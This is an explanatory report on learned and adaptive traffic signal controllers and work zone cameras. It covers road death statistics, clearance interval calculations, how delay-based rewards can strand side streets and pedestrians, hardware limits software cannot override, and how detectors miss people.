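# AI traffic signals and work zone cameras: testing, failures and oversight

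## How adaptive signals and work zone cameras work

Traffic signals give each stream of vehicles or pedestrians a turn to cross an intersection while the streams that would collide with it wait. For decades the turns followed a timetable or a few fixed rules. Many newer systems recalculate the timings as traffic changes, and researchers now use trial and error in a simulator to train software to choose which stream gets the next green light. In a work zone, a stretch of road where construction or maintenance changes the normal traffic layout, cameras help identify drivers who are speeding or holding phones, warn of queues, and check that signs and barriers are still in their planned positions.

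An agency is responsible for these systems, which here means the public body that owns or operates the road, the signal or the camera programme. In the United States, that is usually a city, a county or a state transportation department. Errors in either technology affect people who had no part in choosing it. A signal that does not detect a pedestrian may never show a walk signal, and some people will then cross against traffic. Camera software that mistakes a wallet for a phone can lead police to stop a driver who did nothing wrong.

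### The size of the safety problem

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, counted 39,254 U.S. road deaths in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians and 1,103 cyclists, according to its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) gives an early estimate of 36,640 deaths for 2025 and attributes over a quarter of yearly road deaths to intersections.

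Most intersections have no signal, so that share overstates what better signals could prevent. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which supports state and local governments on road design and maintenance, breaks down the deaths through 2022 in *About Intersection Safety*. That year, 12,036 people died in crashes at intersections and driveways, 4,204 of them where there was a signal. Deaths at signals had risen by about a quarter since 2018, compared with 15% for all road deaths.

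Red-light running played a part in 1,272 of the 4,204 deaths. Hu's *Red light running*, a page of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives 1,086 such deaths for 2023, but the two counts may use different definitions, so they don't show that deaths fell. The 4,204 included 983 pedestrians and 182 cyclists. Only 84 of those 1,165 deaths involved red-light running, so ending the offence would prevent fewer than one in ten of them. FHWA gives no causes for the rest, which could include turning vehicles and people crossing without a walk signal.

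FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026) reports 850 work zone deaths in 2024, down from 905 in 2023. The dead included 673 drivers and passengers and 169 pedestrians and cyclists, a group that includes road workers on foot. Speeding was a factor in 34% of fatal work zone crashes, up from 29% in 2023, and distraction was a factor in more than one in eight. Rear-end collisions, which queue warnings aim to prevent, accounted for 22%. The National Safety Council's *Work Zones* reports that 42,094 people were injured in 2024.

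The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles separate records of worker deaths. The Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Worker Fatalities and Injuries at Road Construction Sites* uses these records to report between 82 and 143 deaths a year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 60% of the workers who died were on foot when a vehicle struck them. Nobody knows how many of those vehicles belonged to passing motorists and how many were construction vehicles. This gap matters for any claim about cameras, because deterring speeding drivers does not stop reversing dump trucks from hitting workers.

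### One car and one pedestrian at a signal

When a car on a side street reaches a main road, a detector first has to register it. The detector may be a wire loop in the pavement, a radar unit, or a camera with software that looks for vehicles in a marked part of the image. A pedestrian who wants to cross the main road normally presses a button, though some intersections have sensors that detect people on foot.

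A request for a green or a walk signal, known as a call, goes to the controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet. Detectors can miss someone who is there (a missed call) or register someone who is not (a false call). A false call wastes a few seconds of green, but a missed call can leave a car or pedestrian without a turn for as long as the fault lasts.

The controller serves calls by phase. A phase is a set of traffic or pedestrian movements that get a green or walk signal together, such as the traffic on the side street and the crosswalk parallel to it. A driver who turns from the side street therefore crosses the path of pedestrians who have a walk signal. Avoiding a collision depends on the driver giving way, unless the agency gives pedestrians their own phase or a head start.

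Before side-street traffic can go, main-road traffic has to clear the intersection. The main road's signal turns yellow, and then all directions usually show red for a moment. Next, the side street gets a green light and pedestrians get a walk signal. When the walk signal ends, a flashing hand tells people not to start crossing and gives those already in the road time to finish. The yellow, all-red and flashing pedestrian times are the clearance intervals, which let people leave the intersection before a conflicting movement starts. Engineers calculate them from speeds and distances. The controller switches the lamps, and a separate piece of hardware called a conflict monitor puts the whole intersection into flashing operation if it senses conflicting or faulty signals.

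### Four ways to decide when the light changes

Intersections differ in the rule that picks the next phase and its length. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, classify signal control by how much it responds to traffic.

Fixed-time signals follow timing plans that engineers draw up from past traffic counts. The controller switches between plans by time of day and day of the week, but does not respond to current traffic. A car on a side street therefore has to wait for its turn even when the main road is empty, and the side street gets a green light even when no one is there.

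Actuated control uses fixed rules to extend or end a signal phase when detectors register traffic. In a typical setup, the controller can skip the side street until a detector registers a vehicle there, then hold the green while cars keep coming, up to a maximum an engineer has set. It does not forecast traffic or optimize for a goal such as minimum delay. Anyone who has the settings can work out what it will do.

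Adaptive control continually recalculates signal timings from measured or predicted traffic, with or without machine learning. SCATS and SCOOT, two widely used systems, do this with traffic-flow models that engineers wrote. They adjust the cycle length (the time for one full round of phases), the splits (each phase's share of the cycle) and the offsets (the lag between one intersection's green and the next one's, which lets a group of cars pass several signals without stopping). *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kitali, 2025) describes a typical modern installation. Detectors collect data on vehicles and congestion, and the roadside cabinet processes the data and forwards them to a cloud-based controller, which computes new timings. The signals then receive the updated greens. Part of the decision may therefore be made far from the street and depend on a communications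 link that can fail.

A learned controller gets its decision rule from training, usually by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Kwesiga and colleagues count this as a form of adaptive control, and it fits the definition above. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "adaptive" alone whether an engineer wrote the rule or training produced it.

### Reinforcement learning at one intersection

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Kwesiga and colleagues applied it to an invented intersection. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and one left-turn lane, and the cross street has one of each. There are no right turns or pedestrians.

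At each decision point, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the *state*. It consists of the number of vehicles in each of the ten lanes, which is a proxy for the queues, and eight numbers that record how long any current green has lasted. On a real street, the vehicle counts would have to come from video detection or from vehicles that transmit their position.

The *action* is the choice of what to serve next. The intersection has eight phases, and two compatible ones can run at once, such as the opposing through movements on the main street, which gives eight permissible pairs. Under a rule that engineers call a barrier, both phases on one street must end before either phase on the other can begin. Minimum green times and clearance intervals always apply. If a pair would break one of these constraints at that moment, the program sets its probability to almost zero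 before choosing. The learned part therefore decides the order and length of the greens but cannot shorten a yellow. A designer could build a learned controller without this safeguard.

The score, or *reward*, is a penalty for delay:

$$r_t = -\sum_{v} \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $d_v$ is the delay of vehicle $v$, and $d_{\max}$ is the longest delay the designers expect, 300 seconds. If three cars are each delayed 30 seconds and a fourth is delayed 60, the reward is −(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2), or −0.5. Clearing the queue sooner brings the reward closer to zero.

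Training took place in SUMO, a traffic simulator commonly used in research. One neural network assigns probabilities to the eight pairs, and a second estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. When an action turns out better than that estimate, the training procedure makes it somewhat more likely in similar states. The procedure limits the size of each adjustment so that one unusually good hour does not undo earlier learning. The researchers ran 5,000 simulated hours of traffic. Performance levelled off after fewer than 500 hours with a single traffic pattern and after about 1,250 with three. No agency could let a controller make its early mistakes on real drivers for that long, so training has to happen in a simulator, and the simulator has to be realistic.

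The learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, on the traffic pattern it was trained on. The baseline was actuated control with optimised settings, which is fairer than the fixed-time plans used in many earlier studies. However, the simulation used SUMO's default driver behaviour, which was not calibrated to a real place.

The reward also has effects that don't show up in the averages. In one test, vehicles turning left from the cross street, only 60 an hour, waited slightly longer than under actuated control. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which adds up delay over all vehicles and so gives little weight to a movement with few of them. The formula leaves out pedestrians, so the reward would be the same even if someone waited at the kerb for five minutes. A designer can add pedestrians to the state and the reward, but has to decide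 how much a minute of their waiting counts relative to a minute of a driver's.

### What an "AI signal" may turn out to be

Vendors and city officials use the phrase "AI signals" for very different products. Some replace the loops in the pavement with cameras and image recognition, while the controller still follows ordinary actuated rules. These products use machine learning only for detection, where it can cause a missed call but has no more control over timing than a loop would. Others are conventional adaptive systems under a newer label. Products that use learned control, as described in the last few paragraphs, are much rarer.

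Descriptions of traffic signal systems can leave the type of control unclear. For Charleston, South Carolina, the Daniel Island News article *Charleston eyes AI-powered traffic signals* describes cameras that track vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, flag near-misses and adjust signal timing dynamically. Tracking road users and flagging near-misses are detection and measurement, but the timing adjustment could be actuated, adaptive or learned. The same ambiguity applies to the "LiDAR-equipped adaptive signal control technology" that the U.S. Department of Transportation promotes in its strategy. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and may detect a pedestrian in the dark better than a camera does, but its use doesn't show how the controller sets the timing.

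As of 2026, actuated control is the norm on American streets; Kwesiga and colleagues call it the prevailing state of practice. Conventional adaptive systems are an established alternative. Kitali studied 42 Florida intersections that used two commercial adaptive systems, InSync and SynchroGreen, and treats AI detection as something an agency can add to such a system. Learned control remains mostly research. Kwesiga and colleagues list obstacles to field use, including limited testing under changing traffic and simplified phase structures that do not match real controllers. No official count of learned controllers on public roads seems to exist, so this judgement rests on the literature and could miss installations that vendors have not publicised. Because InSync and similar systems do not use learned control, crash studies of them are not evidence that learned controllers are safe.

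### Three uses of cameras in work zones

Enforcement is the oldest of the three. An enforcement camera identifies traffic offences that can lead to a warning, a police stop or a fine. The National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) describes the standard photo-radar arrangement, in which a camera identifies a speeding vehicle and a citation follows, typically by mail. Photo radar is appealing because police cannot post an officer at every work zone, but some jurisdictions prohibit it. It does not need machine learning, since radar measures the speed, a fixed threshold triggers the photograph, and a person can read the number plate.

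Radar can't detect phone use, so the camera photographs the driver through the windscreen, and software trained on many such images estimates whether the object in the driver's hand is a phone. Arkansas is one state that does this in its work zones. Because a busy highway would produce thousands of pictures an hour, a person reviews only the software's flags, which are its reports that an image shows a possible offence. The system's precision is the share of flags that are correct.

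Live warnings, by contrast, are meant to reach a driver or worker within seconds. To warn of queues, agencies place sensors upstream of expected congestion and link them to electronic message signs. The system on Interstate 35 in central Texas used radar sensors and portable signs. The National Academies also describe a system that displays "STOPPED TRAFFIC AHEAD" when average speed falls below 15 mph. Such a rule needs a speed measurement and a threshold, but no trained model. Minnesota and Pennsylvania have used signs that warn drivers of slow construction or emergency vehicles entering or leaving the road.

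An alarm for cars that enter the work area is harder to build because it has to distinguish them from the hundreds of cars passing a few feet away and from the contractor's own trucks, which are allowed in. A beam or radar zone along the line of cones can do part of this. Image recognition may do it better, especially where the layout changes every night. A reviewer can discard an image wrongly flagged for phone use, but nobody has time to review an intrusion warning from any sensor before it goes out, so a detection error immediately affects people on the road.

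The third use is inspection. A camera on a patrol vehicle or a pole records the signs, cones and barriers, and someone compares them with the traffic control plan. An inspector can do this by watching the footage, but software needs trained image recognition to spot a fallen sign or a gap in a row of cones, because such faults look different in every scene. Errors here take longer to cause harm, though if the software records a missing sign as present, the sign may stay missing until somebody drives by and notices.

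### Who is responsible for what

Arrangements differ between states and contracts. The table gives the usual pattern.

| System | Maker | Owner and operator | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, actuated or adaptive signal | Private vendors of controllers, detectors and timing software | City, county or state agency; a vendor may host the adaptive software | The agency's traffic engineers |
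| Learned controller | University and company researchers | Researchers, in simulation; an agency in any street trial | Other researchers; the agency before a trial |
| Enforcement camera | Private vendors | Road agency or police, often with a contractor running the equipment | A police officer or trained reviewer, then a court if the driver contests the case |
| Live warning | Vendors of sensors and portable signs | Agency or road works contractor, for the length of the project | The agency's project staff, after the event |
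| Inspection camera | Vendors of cameras and image software | Agency or road works contractor | An inspector who confirms the fault and orders the repair |

Federal bodies publish guidance and pay for some of the equipment, but they don't own the systems, and operating decisions are made locally. Charleston put nearly $200,000 of its 2025 budget into cameras at three intersections on Maybank Highway, while a $1 million federal grant paid for cameras and adaptive signals at nine more on Calhoun Street. To extend the system to Clements Ferry Road, the city would have to coordinate with the state transportation department and Berkeley County, because part of the road lies outside the city limits, according to The Daniel Island News. Decisions about one corridor can therefore involve several public bodies, as well as a vendor that knows the software better than they do.

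That imbalance has caused trouble before, with much simpler technology. In a 2008 comparison of work zone systems, summarised by the National Academies, FHWA found that agencies had expected tested, off-the-shelf products and in several cases had not received them. It advised agencies to talk to vendors early and set aside time to validate new equipment.

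## Setting limits a signal controller cannot override

Before testing any product, an agency can decide what the timing software must never do and put those limits where the software cannot change them. Every signal cabinet already has some of these limits, which prevent conflicting greens and shortened yellows regardless of what chooses the phases. They do much less to prevent long waits, so a signal can obey every clearance rule and still keep a pedestrian at the kerb for ten minutes.

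### From a request to a green light

The outermost layer is the optimiser in a conventional adaptive system, or the learned controller. It sends the cabinet a request for the next phase, or for a longer or shorter green. Designs differ in which requests they allow. The learned controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) can change only the length of each green, up to 60 seconds, and the phases always run in the same order, so every phase comes round within a few minutes. The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained can pick any compatible pair of phases, which is more flexible but does not by itself guarantee that a quiet side street gets a green.

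The signal controller in the cabinet holds the timings that engineers have entered. If the software sends a request to switch four seconds into a green with a ten-second minimum, the controller keeps the green for another six seconds. It then runs the yellow, the all-red and any flashing hand at full length. This stops the software from switching phases faster than drivers can follow, or cutting the clearance time for people still in the road. These limits work only if the software can send requests but cannot change the settings. An agency should find out whether a vendor's product can change them, especially if it runs in the cloud.

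The last layer is the conflict monitor, which reads the voltages on the lamp circuits and compares them with a list of signals that may be lit together. A technician sets this list on the hardware. If a wiring fault or controller failure lights two conflicting greens, the monitor cuts the controller off from the lamps and starts flashing operation. Many models also react to a missing or very short yellow. According to Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state transportation department's version of the national rulebook, the greens then go dark, and drivers see either flashing yellow on the main street and flashing red on the other approaches, or flashing red on every approach.

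The monitor has no information about queues or waiting people. It cannot detect that a side street has had a red light for an hour, because a long red is not an electrical fault. It also allows turning drivers a green light while the crosswalk they turn across has a walk signal.

### Calculating the clearance intervals

The national rulebook is FHWA's Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which states adopt with their own changes. FHWA's *Previous Editions of the MUTCD* lists the current version as the 11th Edition with Revision 1, in effect since March 5, 2026. Section 4F.17 covers yellow and all-red times, both in the national manual and in the edition published by Wisconsin's transportation department (WisDOT). Older training slides from Florida's transportation department (FDOT) cite Section 4D.26 for the same subject, so a vendor's document that cites 4D.26 probably predates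 the 11th Edition.

The Florida slides give a minimum yellow of three seconds. Above the minimum, engineers calculate the yellow from the speed of approaching traffic. Colorado's guidelines, by CDOT (2024), the state's transportation department, also take account of the slope of the road and set a maximum. On level road the usual formula is

$$Y = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

where $t$ is the driver's reaction time, $v$ the approach speed and $a$ a comfortable rate of braking. At 45 mph (66 ft/s), with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 10 ft/s², the yellow is 1 + 66/20, or 4.3 seconds.

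The formula makes the yellow long enough for a driver who is too close to stop to reach the stop line before the red. At 45 mph (66 ft/s), a driver covers 66 feet while reacting and another 218 while braking, or 284 feet in all. A car that keeps going at the same speed covers that distance in 4.3 seconds, which sets the length of the yellow. The all-red then gives that car time to cross. If the other street is 80 feet wide and the car is 20 feet long, the car must travel 100 feet to clear it, which takes 1.5 seconds. On a 4% downhill approach, braking takes longer, and the yellow rises to 4.8 seconds.

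FHWA credits appropriately timed yellow lights with reducing red-light running by 36 to 50% and injury crashes by 12%. Ordinary signals can achieve these reductions without adaptive or learned control.

*Timing Traffic Signals to Accommodate Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from New York State's metropolitan planning organisations (NYSAMPO), gives the 2009 edition's rule for pedestrians. The walk signal should last at least seven seconds, or four where pedestrian numbers allow it. The time after it should be long enough for someone who left the kerb just as the walk signal ended to reach the far side at 3.5 feet per second. The Delaware Administrative Code uses the same walking speed. At that speed, an 80-foot crossing takes 22.9 seconds.

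A person who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs 32 seconds to cross. If they set off as the walk signal ends, they have covered 57 feet when the 22.9 seconds run out and still have nearly two lanes to cross. FHWA's diagram for the 2009 edition also shows a buffer of at least three seconds between the end of the flashing hand and the start of conflicting traffic. An agency may count the buffer towards the 22.9 seconds, but even if it adds three seconds on top, this person is 15 feet short. Research summarised by the National Academies suggested 3.0 feet per second for older people, which gives 26.7 seconds. An agency with a hospital or a retirement home near the crossing can enter a longer time, and software that has no access to the clearance intervals cannot shorten it to reduce delay.

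### Harms that pass every check

A controller can keep to all of these times and still endanger people by which signal phase it runs and when. Minimum greens and clearance intervals don't limit how long a pedestrian waits, and long waits encourage people to cross on red. An 80-foot crossing takes about 30 seconds, including the walk signal, far longer than one car on the side street needs. Software scored on moving vehicles can therefore improve its score by delaying the crossing. CDOT's *Guidelines for Pedestrian Signal Timing* (2024) covers one safeguard, pedestrian recall, in which the controller gives a walk signal in every cycle whether or not anyone has pressed the button.

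Drivers on a side street can have the same problem. If the software never selects their phase, their signal shows a legal red indefinitely, and some will eventually drive through it.

A green can also end when a driver is too close to stop comfortably but too far away to reach the stop line before the red. The 4.3-second yellow is long enough for drivers at 45 mph. At 55 mph, stopping takes 406 feet, but a car covers only 347 feet during the yellow. Engineers call the 59 feet between those distances the dilemma zone. A driver caught there when the green ends may brake hard and be hit from behind, or enter on red.

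A longer yellow would help a driver approaching at high speed, but agencies also choose when the green ends. Chapter 4D of the manual, *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals*, describes the use of detectors well ahead of intersections on fast rural highways to reduce how often the yellow starts as a fast vehicle approaches. An optimiser that ends greens based on queue lengths can undo that reduction, even if every yellow is the right length.

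Queues can also stretch back from one signal through the intersection behind it. Cars stuck there block cross traffic and crosswalks, but neither signal's conflict monitor registers a fault. To prevent this, the upstream signal needs data on how full the road ahead is. Caltrans recommends coordinating signals within half a mile of each other on a major route, and considering coordination even when the signals belong to different agencies.

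### How a delay reward can strand a side street

Studies that look only at vehicles usually base the reward on delay, queue length, waiting time, throughput or speed, according to the review in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026). To see what can go wrong, suppose one car is waiting on a side street while a car arrives on the main road every two seconds. Giving the side street a green would stop the main road for 15 seconds, including clearance. The software looks one minute ahead and picks the option with the least total vehicle delay.

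If the controller switches to the side street, eight main-road cars wait 15, 13, 11 seconds and so on down to 1, for a total of 64 vehicle-seconds. The side-street car waits 5 more seconds while the main road clears, which brings the total to 69. If the controller keeps the main road green, the only delay is the side-street car's 60 seconds. Because 60 is less than 69, the main road stays green. A minute later the totals are the same, because the controller does not count the minute the car has already waited, so the car never gets a turn while the traffic lasts. After an hour, 1,800 main-road drivers have had no delay and the average is two seconds per vehicle, so an agency that looked only at the average would miss the side-street driver's hour-long wait.

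A controller that counted delay over ten minutes would let this car through, since making it wait that long adds 600 vehicle-seconds of delay and switching still adds only 69. Learned controllers do look more than one step ahead, but they usually give later rewards less weight. Heavier traffic on the main road also increases the delay from switching.

A maximum wait of 90 seconds prohibits the software from keeping the main road green once the car has waited that long, regardless of the 69 vehicle-seconds.

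Suppose a pedestrian is also waiting to cross the main road. Serving both takes the green away for about 35 seconds and raises the delay on the main road to 324 vehicle-seconds. If a second of the pedestrian's time counts the same as a second of a driver's, the total delay is 120 seconds if the signal waits another minute and 334 seconds if it switches. The controller would switch only if the pedestrian's time counted almost five times as much. Adding a pedestrian term therefore does not guarantee a walk signal, and the agency needs to know how heavily the term is weighted.

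How steeply the penalty rises with waiting time also affects the longest waits. *DeCoR* (2026) tested a reward that includes the longest waits of drivers and pedestrians. In simulation, a penalty that rose in proportion to the wait cut the longest vehicle wait by 21.6% but the longest pedestrian wait by only 1%. When the penalty rose exponentially, the cuts were 31.8% and 17.8%. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) instead counts the total time that vehicles still at the intersection have already waited. Releasing a car that has waited five minutes takes 300 seconds off that total, so the incentive to release a car grows the longer it waits. The proposed design still adds a fairness term.

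Designers can also remove such protection. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), the reward penalises waiting time so that a few vehicles don't wait indefinitely. The researchers dropped that penalty for a simulated network based on Monaco, where road lengths vary a lot, because it could destabilise coordination between the signals. An agency that read only the general description of the reward could miss the change.

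### Collisions as part of the reward

*CFLight* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a signal controller to avoid collisions. The controller can let left-turning drivers go at the same time as oncoming traffic, which moves more cars, or hold them for a separate phase. The basic reward gives equal weight to the number of collisions and the total waiting time. When a collision happens in the simulator, the program returns to the moment before it, and a second trained model predicts what would have happened under other phases. These predictions become extra training examples.

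The best-known result from this work is a 93.1% reduction in collisions at an invented intersection, from 19 with a standard learned controller to 1.3 with CFLight-Loss. CFLight-Loss also raised average delay from 4 to 30 seconds and let 1,107 vehicles through instead of 1,786, which left fewer vehicles that could collide. An earlier safety method that didn't replay collisions had already reduced them to 1.8, so replaying them contributed only a small part of the 93.1%.

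Another version, CFLight-R, looks more useful, with 2.5 collisions, an average delay of 8.7 seconds and no loss of traffic. In a model of an intersection in Cologne, it cut collisions from 40 to about 5, but delay rose from 5.5 to 20 seconds.

The collisions come from a simulator setting that gives drivers a 0.4 probability of ignoring vehicles they should give way to. Real drivers give way far more reliably, so the counts may help to rank controllers but can't predict crashes on a street. The reward is also hard to balance. When Li and colleagues trained on collisions alone, the Cologne model had 6.9 collisions and an average delay of 707 seconds. No matter how heavy the penalty for collisions is, the trained controller can still choose the riskier phase. If an agency considers turns across oncoming traffic too dangerous at some location, it can remove that phase from the signal controller,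 which then can't choose it whatever the reward.

### Limits outside the reward

*UCATSC* (Bodagala and Bodagala, 2026) took the second approach, with a controller that is adaptive but not learned. Every second, it estimates the queues from camera data, predicts the effects of each legal action over the next 30 seconds, and discards any action that would break either of two limits. The estimated chance that a vehicle is in the dilemma zone when the light turns yellow may not exceed 5%, and no movement may go more than 120 seconds without a green (90 in the stress tests). It then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted penalty, which is based mainly on queues.

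The researchers tested UCATSC in the SUMO traffic simulator at one intersection with two phases. Its average delay over eight combinations of camera quality and traffic was 14.9 seconds, compared with 19.2 for fixed-time signals and 18.6 for a basic learned controller. Neither UCATSC nor the fixed-time signals ever ended a green with a vehicle in the dilemma zone, as the paper defines it. The learned controller did so about once in 1,900 greens, and UCATSC without the dilemma-zone limit did so about once in 800. The limit added only 0.02 seconds of delay.

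The starvation test had heavy north–south traffic and light traffic on the side street. With the waiting limit and the maximum green both switched off, the longest gap between side-street greens averaged 1,881 seconds, more than 31 minutes, even though every minimum green and clearance interval was correct. With both safeguards on, the longest gap was 64 seconds, and average delay for all vehicles fell from 15.5 to 12.1 seconds. In a similar test with only the waiting limit switched off and an ordinary 60-second maximum green, the longest gap was 68 seconds. At this simple intersection, the maximum green, which agencies have used for decades, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the longest gap. On many real signals, however, the maximum starts to count only when another phase has a call, so a missed call can keep the count from starting.

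The gap between greens is an imperfect measure because it keeps growing when no one is waiting. In the starvation test, two simple controllers that serve the longest queue had gaps of 193 seconds, but their side-street drivers were delayed by an average of only 12 seconds, compared with 32 under UCATSC. A limit on the wait after a call addresses the harm more directly, but a limit on the gap is still a useful backup if the detector fails.

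The two limits can also conflict. If fast cars keep arriving on the main road, there may be no safe moment to end the green before the side street reaches its waiting limit. Bodagala and Bodagala guarantee the waiting limit only when some legal sequence of actions can meet it. An agency has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

The researchers also tried the dilemma-zone check as a filter on the learned controller. Violations fell from 1.5 per thousand greens to none, but average delay was 138 seconds, compared with 18 for UCATSC. They conclude that a filter is no substitute for planning within the limits. However, the learned controller's delay was already 137 seconds without the filter, so the experiment shows that this controller was poor but does not show how a better one would perform with a filter.

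On a simulated road with three closely spaced signals, UCATSC cut average delay from 69 seconds under fixed-time control to 36. But the road between the signals was more than 85% full for 49 seconds on average, which never happened with fixed timing. In this test, the researchers had penalized blocked roads in the objective instead of setting a limit, and the penalty was too weak. The learned controller's average delay was 2.6 seconds, but that excluded vehicles still waiting, and the controller let only 830 vehicles through, compared with 2,209 under fixed timing.

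None of these results covers pedestrians. The risk estimates depend on assumed speeds and camera errors, and the only physical test used a small-scale model of an intersection.

Some evidence for fixed safety rules comes from a conventional adaptive system in use on real streets. *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations* (Nader Nezhad and Mohammed, 2026) describes 117 junctions in Doha where the agency suppressed certain phases, mostly only at night and at other quiet times. Opposite directions no longer had a straight-ahead green together, and critical approaches got three to four seconds of extra all-red. Red-light entries fell by about 18% at the treated junctions and hardly changed at comparison sites, while delay rose by 3 to 5%. The results cannot separate the effect of the longer all-red from that of the changed phases, and the researchers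 left pedestrians and cyclists to later work. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) proposes fairness changes for systems like SCOOT and SCATS. Recent research on fair signals has mostly studied learned controllers instead.

### Turning a trained controller into readable rules

With either approach, an agency that buys a learned controller still can't see how it decides. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert a trained controller into a short formula. Their method, PPL-TSC, first records the trained controller's decisions. A large language model then proposes formulas that give each phase a score, and the phase with the highest score gets the green. PPL-TSC sends back formulas that break basic principles, for example if more waiting traffic lowers a phase's score. It then adjusts a constant for each phase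 to match the trained controller more closely, and keeps the formulas with the best combination of agreement with that controller and travel time.

One easy-to-follow formula, for an intersection in Hangzhou, gives a phase a higher score when the queues it serves are long compared with those on the roads they lead to. The phase that is already green gets a small bonus, which avoids needless switching. In simulation, the formula's choice matched its teacher's 93% of the time, and average travel time was 84 seconds, against 86 for the teacher.

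Average agreement across 35 combinations of road network and traffic ranged from 48 to 84%, depending on the teacher. Travel times improved on average for four of the six types of teacher. But the formulas with 84% agreement made travel times 18% longer, because small differences in when to switch signals added up. At these levels of agreement, approving the formula does not amount to approving the teacher, so the agency would have to install the formula itself.

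The Hangzhou formula contains no term for time already waited. Its constant for one phase is −0.34, while two others have +0.42, so that phase needs more traffic than they do to get a green light. A single car in that phase could wait for as long as other phases score higher. An engineer reading the formula can spot this in a minute and add a maximum wait in the signal controller. Xie and colleagues measured travel time and agreement with the teacher, but not near-collisions or pedestrian waits, so a readable formula still needs the same limits as any other software.

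### Limits to write into a specification

The table matches each hazard with a limit and the layer that can enforce it. A standard cabinet covers most of these hazards if the agency enters the right settings. The agency has to specify an extra check for queues that block another junction.

| Hazard | Limit | Enforcing layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | A fixed list of signals that may be lit together | Signal controller, with the conflict monitor as backup |
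| Green too short for drivers to use | Minimum green for each phase | Signal controller |
| Driver unable to stop, or still crossing when other traffic starts | Yellow and all-red calculated from actual speeds, slope and width (4.3 and 1.5 seconds in the 45 mph example) | Signal controller; many conflict monitors catch only a missing or very short yellow |
| Slow pedestrian still in the road | Clearance time for the people who use the crossing (80 feet takes 22.9 seconds at 3.5 ft/s and 32 at 2.5 ft/s) | Signal controller |
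| Long pedestrian wait | Maximum wait after the button press, or a walk signal in every cycle | Signal controller |
| Side street never served | Maximum green for competing phases, plus a maximum gap between greens that does not depend on a detector | Signal controller |
| Green ending with a fast driver in the dilemma zone | Green continues until the driver has passed, up to a stated maximum | Signal controller with advance detectors, or a check on the software's requests |
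| Queue blocking another junction | No green towards a road that is nearly full | A check on the software's requests, with data from the next junction |

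## Testing whether signals detect everyone who uses the road

If a signal's maximum wait starts only when it receives a call (a request for a green or walk signal), the limit does not protect someone at the kerb whom the detector misses. This is true of actuated control, conventional adaptive systems and learned controllers. An agency therefore has to test the detectors separately from the timing software, and the tests have to include the children, wheelchair users and cyclists who use the intersection as well as adults on foot.

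### What follows from a missed call or a false call

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross the 80-foot main road from the earlier example, at an intersection that relies on a camera instead of a button, and the camera fails to detect them. When a car arrives on the side street, the controller gives it a 10-second green, a 3.5-second yellow and a 1.5-second all-red, but shows no walk signal because there was no pedestrian call. If the pedestrian gives up waiting and starts crossing when the car gets its green, they have 15 seconds before main-road traffic starts. At 3.5 feet per second, they will have covered about 52 feet by then, with more than two lanes still to cross. A registered call would have given them about 30 seconds. If no car arrives, the pedestrian may not get a green to follow.

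Some systems also monitor the crosswalk and hold the signal for slow walkers. At this crossing, someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs about nine seconds more than the standard clearance time. If a turning truck hides them from the sensor, the system won't add that time. Extensions are therefore safest when added to a clearance time that already suits most people. If an agency shortens the standard time and relies on the sensor to add it back, each missed detection becomes more dangerous.

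Cyclists can lose time in a similar way. If the detector at an actuated signal stops detecting a cyclist who is slow to move off, the green may end at its minimum, which engineers often set for cars.

A false call mostly just delays drivers. In the earlier example, one crossing held up the main road for 324 vehicle-seconds. Twenty false calls an hour would add 6,480 vehicle-seconds of delay, or an average of 3.6 seconds for each of the 1,800 drivers. That is a small delay, but drivers who keep stopping at an empty crosswalk may start to ignore its signal, which would put pedestrians at risk.

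Image-recognition software gives each possible person a confidence score and counts those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed calls but increases false ones, so a vendor can improve either figure by worsening the other. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often each error occurs. If nobody is waiting 95% of the time, a broken camera that never registers anyone is right 95% of the time.

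Detector errors can also distort safety research. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) used signal detectors to count vehicles that entered intersections on red. Approaches with more red entries appeared to have fewer crashes, contrary to earlier studies, partly because the detectors at the chosen intersections could not reliably exclude drivers turning right on red, which is often legal.

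### How each kind of detector fails

The table lists typical weaknesses that follow from how each sensor works. Products differ, and many combine two sensors to cover each other's gaps.

| Detector | Typical missed calls | Typical false calls |
|---|---|---|
| Induction loop (senses metal above a wire in the pavement) | Pedestrians, always; bicycles with little metal or away from the wire; everything, if the wire breaks | A large vehicle in the next lane; a fault that leaves the call permanently on |
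| Video camera | People in darkness, glare, fog or heavy snow, or behind a truck; anyone outside the marked zone after the camera shifts | Shadows, or headlights reflected on a wet road |
| Thermal camera (senses heat) | People against pavement about as warm as they are; people behind vehicles; anyone in dense fog | Warm objects such as engines or sunlit surfaces |
| Radar | People standing still, with units that rely on movement; people close together or near large metal objects | Reflections from vehicles, poles or signs |
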